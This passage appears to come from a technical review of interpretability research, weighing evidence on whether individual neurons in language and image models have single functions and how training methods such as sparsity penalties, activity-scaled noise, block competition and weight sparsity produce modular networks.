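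$$a\,w = a^+ w + a^-(-w), \qquad a^+ = \max(a, 0), \quad a^- = \max(-a, 0)$$

Each part, or pole, has one kind of input and one output direction. The chess pole adds $w$ and the baking pole adds $-w$, and the two are never active at the same position. A later neuron whose gate reads along $w$ distinguishes them by opening for chess and closing for baking. Which pole counts as positive is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u$ and $w$ leaves the network's function unchanged. There is therefore no reason to look only at positive activity in a layer of this kind.

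The split changes what researchers count, but the invented neuron as a whole still has two unrelated functions, and setting it to zero removes both. The neuron resembles the toy network of Olah, Turner and Conerly that stores two features in one dimension, arguably a mild form of superposition. The split also can't explain the older evidence from InceptionV1 or Anthropic's one-layer model, because both used ReLU, which allows no negative activity.

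### An estimate of 90%

Nick Cammarata helped find the circuit that seemed to store a car among dog neurons, and he now thinks he misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By these estimates, almost no poles have two clear but unrelated jobs.

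The estimate is for poles, so the figure for whole neurons would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still differ.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number, because it depends on how much weak activity the analyst includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool listed some seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

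He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original job extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the combination less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether the neuron now has one job, because the rest of the network may process spelling and home repairs separately. A chain of associations can also connect many things that have no common function.

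The experiments on image networks are harder to dismiss. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new one. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't why the original InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret, although it comes from one family of image classifiers and depends on judgements about which neurons look interpretable.

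*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron always adds the same vector $w$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity, so it can have the same effect on two very different texts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 adds the direction for "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron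 doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activity is negative, so the effect comes from $-w$, and a study limited to positive activity would miss this effect.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to re-examine three objections to neurons, and checked their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
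| A neuron responds to many unrelated things | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| The network represents concepts differently from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts involve many neurons | They do, but the neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact |

Unlike Cammarata's 90%, the 1% figure measures what a neuron adds in a single case, so the "John" neuron counts as having one function even though Gospels and password crackers have nothing else in common. In Lange and colleagues' terms for clusters, the two cases differ upstream and match downstream. Someone who wants to know what a model is detecting would still need to distinguish them.

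A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons steered models about as well as methods that require training, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering uses a neuron's output vector, whereas detection depends on what activates the neuron. We would expect these results if neurons had cleaner outputs than inputs, though a trained classifier also has the advantage of combining many signals.

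### Small circuits made of neurons

Good labels for single neurons don't show that neurons are an efficient way to describe a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is".

Arora and colleagues looked for the fewest parts that would reproduce the model's preference for the right verb when everything else was replaced with its average value. They also required that removing only those parts eliminate the preference. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than the features of sparse autoencoders, but Arora and colleagues point out that these studies used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after $W_{out}$ has mixed the neurons together, rather than the neurons'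 own activity. Those coordinates have no special status, because one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the network computes. When they used the neurons' activity before this mixing, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

This result closely matches one of the tests proposed earlier. If neurons are natural units, describing an MLP layer in arbitrary directions should take many more parts than describing it neuron by neuron. The match isn't exact because an output vector in this model has fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons.

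Sparse autoencoders still had a small advantage until the researchers changed how they ranked the neurons. Their first method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over ten steps between two inputs. The second, RelP, needs only one step. It works like attribution patching, except that a simplified copy of the model computes the preference. In this copy, the nonlinear steps are frozen at their values for the current input, so SiLU, for example, becomes multiplication by a constant. The researchers used the copy only for ranking and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features in circuits of the same size.

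The connections were less sparse. Recovering more than 80% of the preference took about 100,000 connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons. The removal test is also the weaker kind, which replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Neurons match sparse autoencoders here, but nobody has shown that these circuits would hold up under an adversarial search.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied how the chat version of the same model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

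| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

Each neuron's label includes the sign of its activity. Thirteen of the circuit's 23 neurons have negative activity, so considering only positive values would miss more than half of them.

The researchers multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "State" could change the model's first choice in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

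These interventions show that some neurons have strong and predictable effects. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the neurons need to be grouped in a principled way.

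### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, where Cammarata also works, studied a larger sample of neurons. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports treating a neuron's positive and negative values separately, since both extremes matter.

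They then traced which earlier parts of the surrounding circuits drive each neuron and how later parts use its output, and grouped these roles into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as those with several distinct modes.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when telling the neuron's typical passages from random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description of the neuron's main function is usually enough. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activity, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only the damage that such a replacement could reverse. The remaining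 27% is a useful measure of what a short description leaves out.

Two replies question how far these results generalise. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of prompts matters, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's rare second function might appear only in such situations.

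inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Holding the rise in loss at 2.9%, they measured how many neurons each model needs per token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
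|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma model, this was still 21.5% of all neurons, far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The 7.8% also excludes an extra expert that is always on. Including it raises the share to about 18% under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together.

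The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity. If an expert received only legal text, almost any neuron in it would look like a legal neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token.

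An account of a single prediction can therefore be extremely long even if every label is correct. These findings don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because 286,000 neurons could each have one function. The researchers plan to test the 90% estimate directly.

### One job per neuron, and one neuron per job

A neuron that has only one function may share it with other neurons. Suppose 50 neurons all represent facts about Paris, and each adds 0.2 to the score of the right answer. Each neuron has a clear meaning, but removing one takes away only 2% of the 10 points they add together. The group of 50 is the part that someone could study or remove as a module.

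In both Shone and Dunlap's findings on facts and Cammarata's larger image networks, the neuron is a readable piece of a larger function. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and Cammarata's networks divide the representation of cars among several neurons.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that networks close to full capacity compress features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, because superposition in both places would produce too much interference. This gives a theoretical reason to expect single neurons to be readable. Part of the evidence is that VPD finds fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are neurons. The four-layer model has 12,288 neurons, while VPD used 9,972 subcomponents in its attention and MLP matrices combined.

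That count is evidence against the idea that the model's neurons hold far more functions than their number, but it doesn't show that a subcomponent corresponds to a single neuron. If the model has fewer mechanisms than neurons, some mechanisms probably use several neurons, and VPD might describe those groups more briefly than a list of neurons could. The VPD study leaves this open because it compared its results with transcoders and not with neurons.

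Groups of clear neurons can also cross layers. In the Dallas example, each of the six groups includes neurons from at least two layers, and Han and colleagues' neurons for kinds of task are similarly spread. If a neuron's output means much the same in most layers, as Shone and Dunlap found, neurons in different layers can contribute to the same result. Labels can't show whether such a group carries out one function jointly, forms a chain or contains duplicates. Finding out requires the kinds of removal described for mechanisms that run through several layers.

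Attention needs separate evidence, since a head can write in many directions and at least one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seems to have three functions. The neuron circuits also leave part of attention unexplained, because RelP freezes the attention patterns when it scores neurons, so the scores leave out a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. A circuit can therefore trace the information that moves from "Dallas" to the end of the question without explaining why a head attended to "Dallas".

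## How training produces modules

Ordinary training rewards a network only for accurate outputs. If a task consists of two unrelated jobs, a network can keep them in separate neurons, or mix their signals in an early layer and separate them later. Both approaches can be equally accurate, and there are far more ways to mix the jobs than to keep them apart. So if modules appear, something other than accuracy must favour them.

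Several recent experiments deliberately add a pressure towards modules to show what it does to a network. The best evidence on whether ordinary training contains a similar pressure comes from the ordinary networks that the researchers trained for comparison.

### Explanations from simulated evolution

Biologists studied this problem first, using programs that make random changes to a population of networks and keep the ones that best meet a goal. The resulting networks are almost always non-modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because there are so many possible connections between modules that at least one of them nearly always improves performance.

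Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved networks toward a goal that changed over time, with each new goal combining the same sub-goals differently. For example, a network might first have to detect whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is an object on either side. According to a summary in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks evolved one module per sub-goal, and after each change evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. It is also unclear how to design training problems with goals of this kind.

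Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes their task, in which a small neural network takes eight pixels as input and has to indicate whether there are objects on both sides. The network can process each side separately and then combine the results. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. When selection also favoured fewer connections, modular networks evolved. Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection penalty and selection for adaptability could work together. Selection for adaptability can't favour modules until there are enough of them to speed up adaptation, and the penalty could produce the first ones.

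A network with few connections can look modular whatever it does. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* reports a control with 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections. The networks had no task, and the only requirement was that every input had a path to the output. Those with fewer connections tended to have more modular wiring. An experiment that penalizes connections should therefore compare its networks with random ones that have equally few connections.

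A third explanation is that modules form when one network has to do many things at once, which is closer to how people train language models. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules arise when a network of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selecting for two patterns raised modularity more in networks with fewer connections, so the combination of several tasks and sparse wiring may produce the most modularity.

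### A penalty on weights

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested that combination in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and received two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$. It had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, keeping the last seven bits of each result. Each rule had its own seven outputs. Training minimised the average error plus a penalty on the weights:

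$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} L_r + l\,\sum_B \operatorname{mean}_{w \in B} |w|^{\gamma}$$

$L_r$ is the error on rule $r$, $B$ runs over the weight matrices and $l$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an L1 penalty, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero during training.

To see which rules a weight serves, the researchers removed one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's concentration score is

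$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

A weight that serves a single rule scores 1, a weight shared equally by two rules scores 0.375, and a weight shared equally by all five rules scores 0. A layer's score is the average over its weights, with important weights counting more. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the last hidden layer's median score across 30 networks was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a penalty of strength 1 and 0.883 with a penalty of strength 5. The first layer remained much less specialised.

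An L2 penalty ($\gamma = 2$) of the same strength did much less. A neuron can read a signal from one coordinate with a weight of 1, or from a diagonal direction with two weights of about 0.71. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours using one coordinate.

Shi and colleagues also removed every weight except those that mattered for one rule. The network could still follow that rule but became worse at the others. Their definitions guarantee this decline, whether or not the hidden layers contain modules. A weight that connects directly to another rule's outputs can't affect the chosen rule's outputs, so its importance for the chosen rule is zero. The procedure therefore removes it, which disconnects the other rules' outputs from the hidden layers. The concentration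 scores are better evidence of modules, although they too may partly reflect the separate outputs. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight into that neuron automatically scores 1.

The researchers also rebuilt the fifth rule by passing the addition part's answer to the multiplication part, without further training. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, this worked at least as well as the full network. But it also worked without the penalty, and one could do the same with two complete copies of any network that adds and multiplies, so the result is weak evidence that the parts are separate inside the network.

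### Noise that grows with activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* produces modular wiring without penalising the number of connections. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learns four unrelated functions, each of a different input. During training, every neuron's activity $h$ receives noise with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, more active neurons were noisier, and the weights formed four clear clusters, one per function. These clusters did not form when $\alpha$ was 0, which made all neurons equally noisy. A network with only linear neurons formed no clusters even with $\alpha = 2$.

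For a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$. With $\alpha = 0$, the activity drops out of the formula and only an L2 penalty is left, which doesn't favour any particular set of directions. With $\alpha$ above 0, a neuron is costly when it is active and has large outgoing weights. Training can reduce this cost by making neurons respond to one input and stay quiet for the rest.

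Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty and so probably does little to make them modular. Dropout could do more, because switching off a neuron at random changes its output by its full activity, so the noise variance grows with $h^2$, as when $\alpha = 2$. This would fit the lower n-cuts of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout, though near-copies of neurons may explain part of that difference.

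Stronger noise made the clusters clearer but also increased the error. The amount of training data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, so a method that works for four functions may be impractical for hundreds.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of neurons compete for images. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four blocks. For each image, only the block with the strongest response stays on. A routing penalty shapes the competition:

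$$L_{\text{route}} = \operatorname{mean}_x H(q(x)) - H(\bar q)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the distribution of image $x$ over the blocks, $\bar q$ is its average over many images, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when one block dominates. The first term encourages one block to dominate for each image, and the second keeps it from being the same block every time. The penalty doesn't use class labels, but it favours dividing the images among the blocks.

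On a set of 100 image classes, the network classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the winning block and an image's class was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network and a maximum of 1.39 for four blocks. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

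The removal test is less clear. The researchers assigned each class to the block that most often responded most strongly to it, then removed one block at a time. The drops below are in percentage points and come from one training run of each network:

| Training | Layer | Drop on the block's own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
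| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

Competition made a substantial difference only in the third layer. In the second layer, arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network did almost as well as those trained with competition. Removing the block that responds most strongly to a class will usually hurt that class most, even if the blocks have no special roles.

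The researchers also chose the number of blocks and their positions, and training adjusted only their widths. With 8 or 16 blocks, the network divided the classes more finely. The experiment therefore shows that training can give separate functions to blocks the researchers designed, but it can't show how many modules a network would form by itself.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed induced modules come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. The sparsity also gives the coordinates of the residual stream a special status they normally lack, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros with other numbers.

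The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head) that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in ordinary dense ones.

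The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Simon's definition of near-decomposability requires such weak links to everything else. Other circuits are less isolated. The six main channels of a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections, and parts omitted from its description add another 1,217.

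The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as predicted. Dense models of similar ability did too, so they may count in a similar way, though they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and lower loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful. Their main test removes everything outside the circuit at once, and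 some concepts are still spread over several neurons and channels that also do other things.

They tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse one alongside a dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The dense model evidently represents the type of mark in a direction that the bridge can recover. But they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so this doesn't show that the two models use the same circuit. The method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one by one, but not the weights of dense models.

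### Overlap before any learning

Studies of finished networks can't show whether training created a pattern or kept one that was already there. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, therefore trained a language model from scratch, using the same design as Pythia-410M with its 410 million weights, and measured it at every early step. They used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP neurons for each of 14 tasks, following Han and colleagues' study of task overlaps.

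Two of the tasks required a noun to agree with "this" or "these", one with regular nouns such as "books" and the other with irregular ones such as "children". Before training, when the weights were random, these tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Two random sets of this size would share 1%. Li and Li's baseline was 4.2%, the average overlap of each task with a third version that puts an adjective before the noun. During training, the overlap of the first two tasks rose in two jumps, near steps 19 and 80, and ended between 53% and 61%.

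Li and Li leave the mechanism open, but Pythia's design suggests an explanation. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within a layer, so the first MLP's input depends only on the current token. If the prompts end in "this" or "these", the two prompts give that MLP different inputs, which changes the activity of the same neurons in both tasks. If the prompts end in an adjective, the last token is the same in both, so the activity of neurons in the first MLP can't differ there. Consistent with this, Li and Li found that the first layer's scores were exactly zero for the adjective task, while the layer held around 40% of the top neurons for the other two. Inserting a random word after "this" or "these" didn't remove the first layer's contribution, which doesn't obviously fit this explanation but would if the inserted words differed between the two prompts.

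This explanation also means the baseline is too low for a fair comparison, since the adjective task can't share any first-layer neurons with the others. The initial overlap is real, but "3.6 times the baseline" probably exaggerates it.

The early pattern influenced which tasks would share neurons much more than which neurons they would share. Only 10% to 22% of each task's top neurons at step 85 had been in its top set at step 1. Li and Li found that the neurons shared by the first two tasks received 2.3 to 2.7 times as much gradient as the adjective task's neurons, but the optimiser rescales its steps, so the weights of the two groups changed by similar amounts. These data don't show why the overlap grew.

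The physical reasoning tasks, by contrast, shared neurons with each other about as much as with tasks from other domains in 81 of the first 85 steps, and the model was barely learning them. This supports Han and colleagues, because it suggests that the similar layout of these prompts doesn't produce a group by itself. But the study covers only two runs of one model, its main result concerns one grammatical construction, and the runs stop after about 165 steps, roughly a thousandth of Pythia's usual training.

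Overlap that exists before training affects how to interpret overlap in a finished model. If two tasks share 13% of their top neurons after training, that is much stronger evidence of learning if they shared 1% beforehand than if they shared 10%. The control is to repeat the measurement on untrained copies of the same model, with the same prompts and cutoff, and compare each pair of tasks before and after training. Using several random starting points would show how much the initial overlap varies. GPT-2 small, the control that Han and colleagues used, can't replace this comparison because it is a trained model with a different design.

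Subtracting the initial overlap from the final one would be wrong, because training can replace the shared neurons without changing the percentage. It is better to report both percentages and how many of the shared neurons stayed the same. Removal experiments are less affected by this problem, because an untrained model has no abilities for the removal to damage.

### Using induced modules as evidence

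Networks trained to be modular show that modular solutions exist and that gradient-based training can find them. They also point to pressures to look for in ordinary training, such as dropout. They can't show that ordinary networks contain the same modules, because each method adds something that ordinary training usually lacks.

The ordinary networks in these experiments mostly showed weak specialisation, but their scores don't rule out modules, because the scores measure only single weights, single neurons or fixed blocks of neurons. A network that separates two functions along directions that don't line up with individual neurons or blocks would score poorly on all of them. The extra compute that weight-sparse transformers need also doesn't measure how entangled dense ones are, since part of it comes from hardware built for dense matrices and from imperfect training methods.

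Induced modules could be most useful for testing decomposition methods. Researchers could take a weight-sparse model with a known circuit, rotate its residual stream so that the zeros disappear but the outputs stay the same, and check whether parameter decomposition recovers the circuit. If it did, they could apply the same method to a dense model trained on the same data. Finding a matching circuit there would be much stronger evidence than a bridge, because nobody would have trained either model to match the other.
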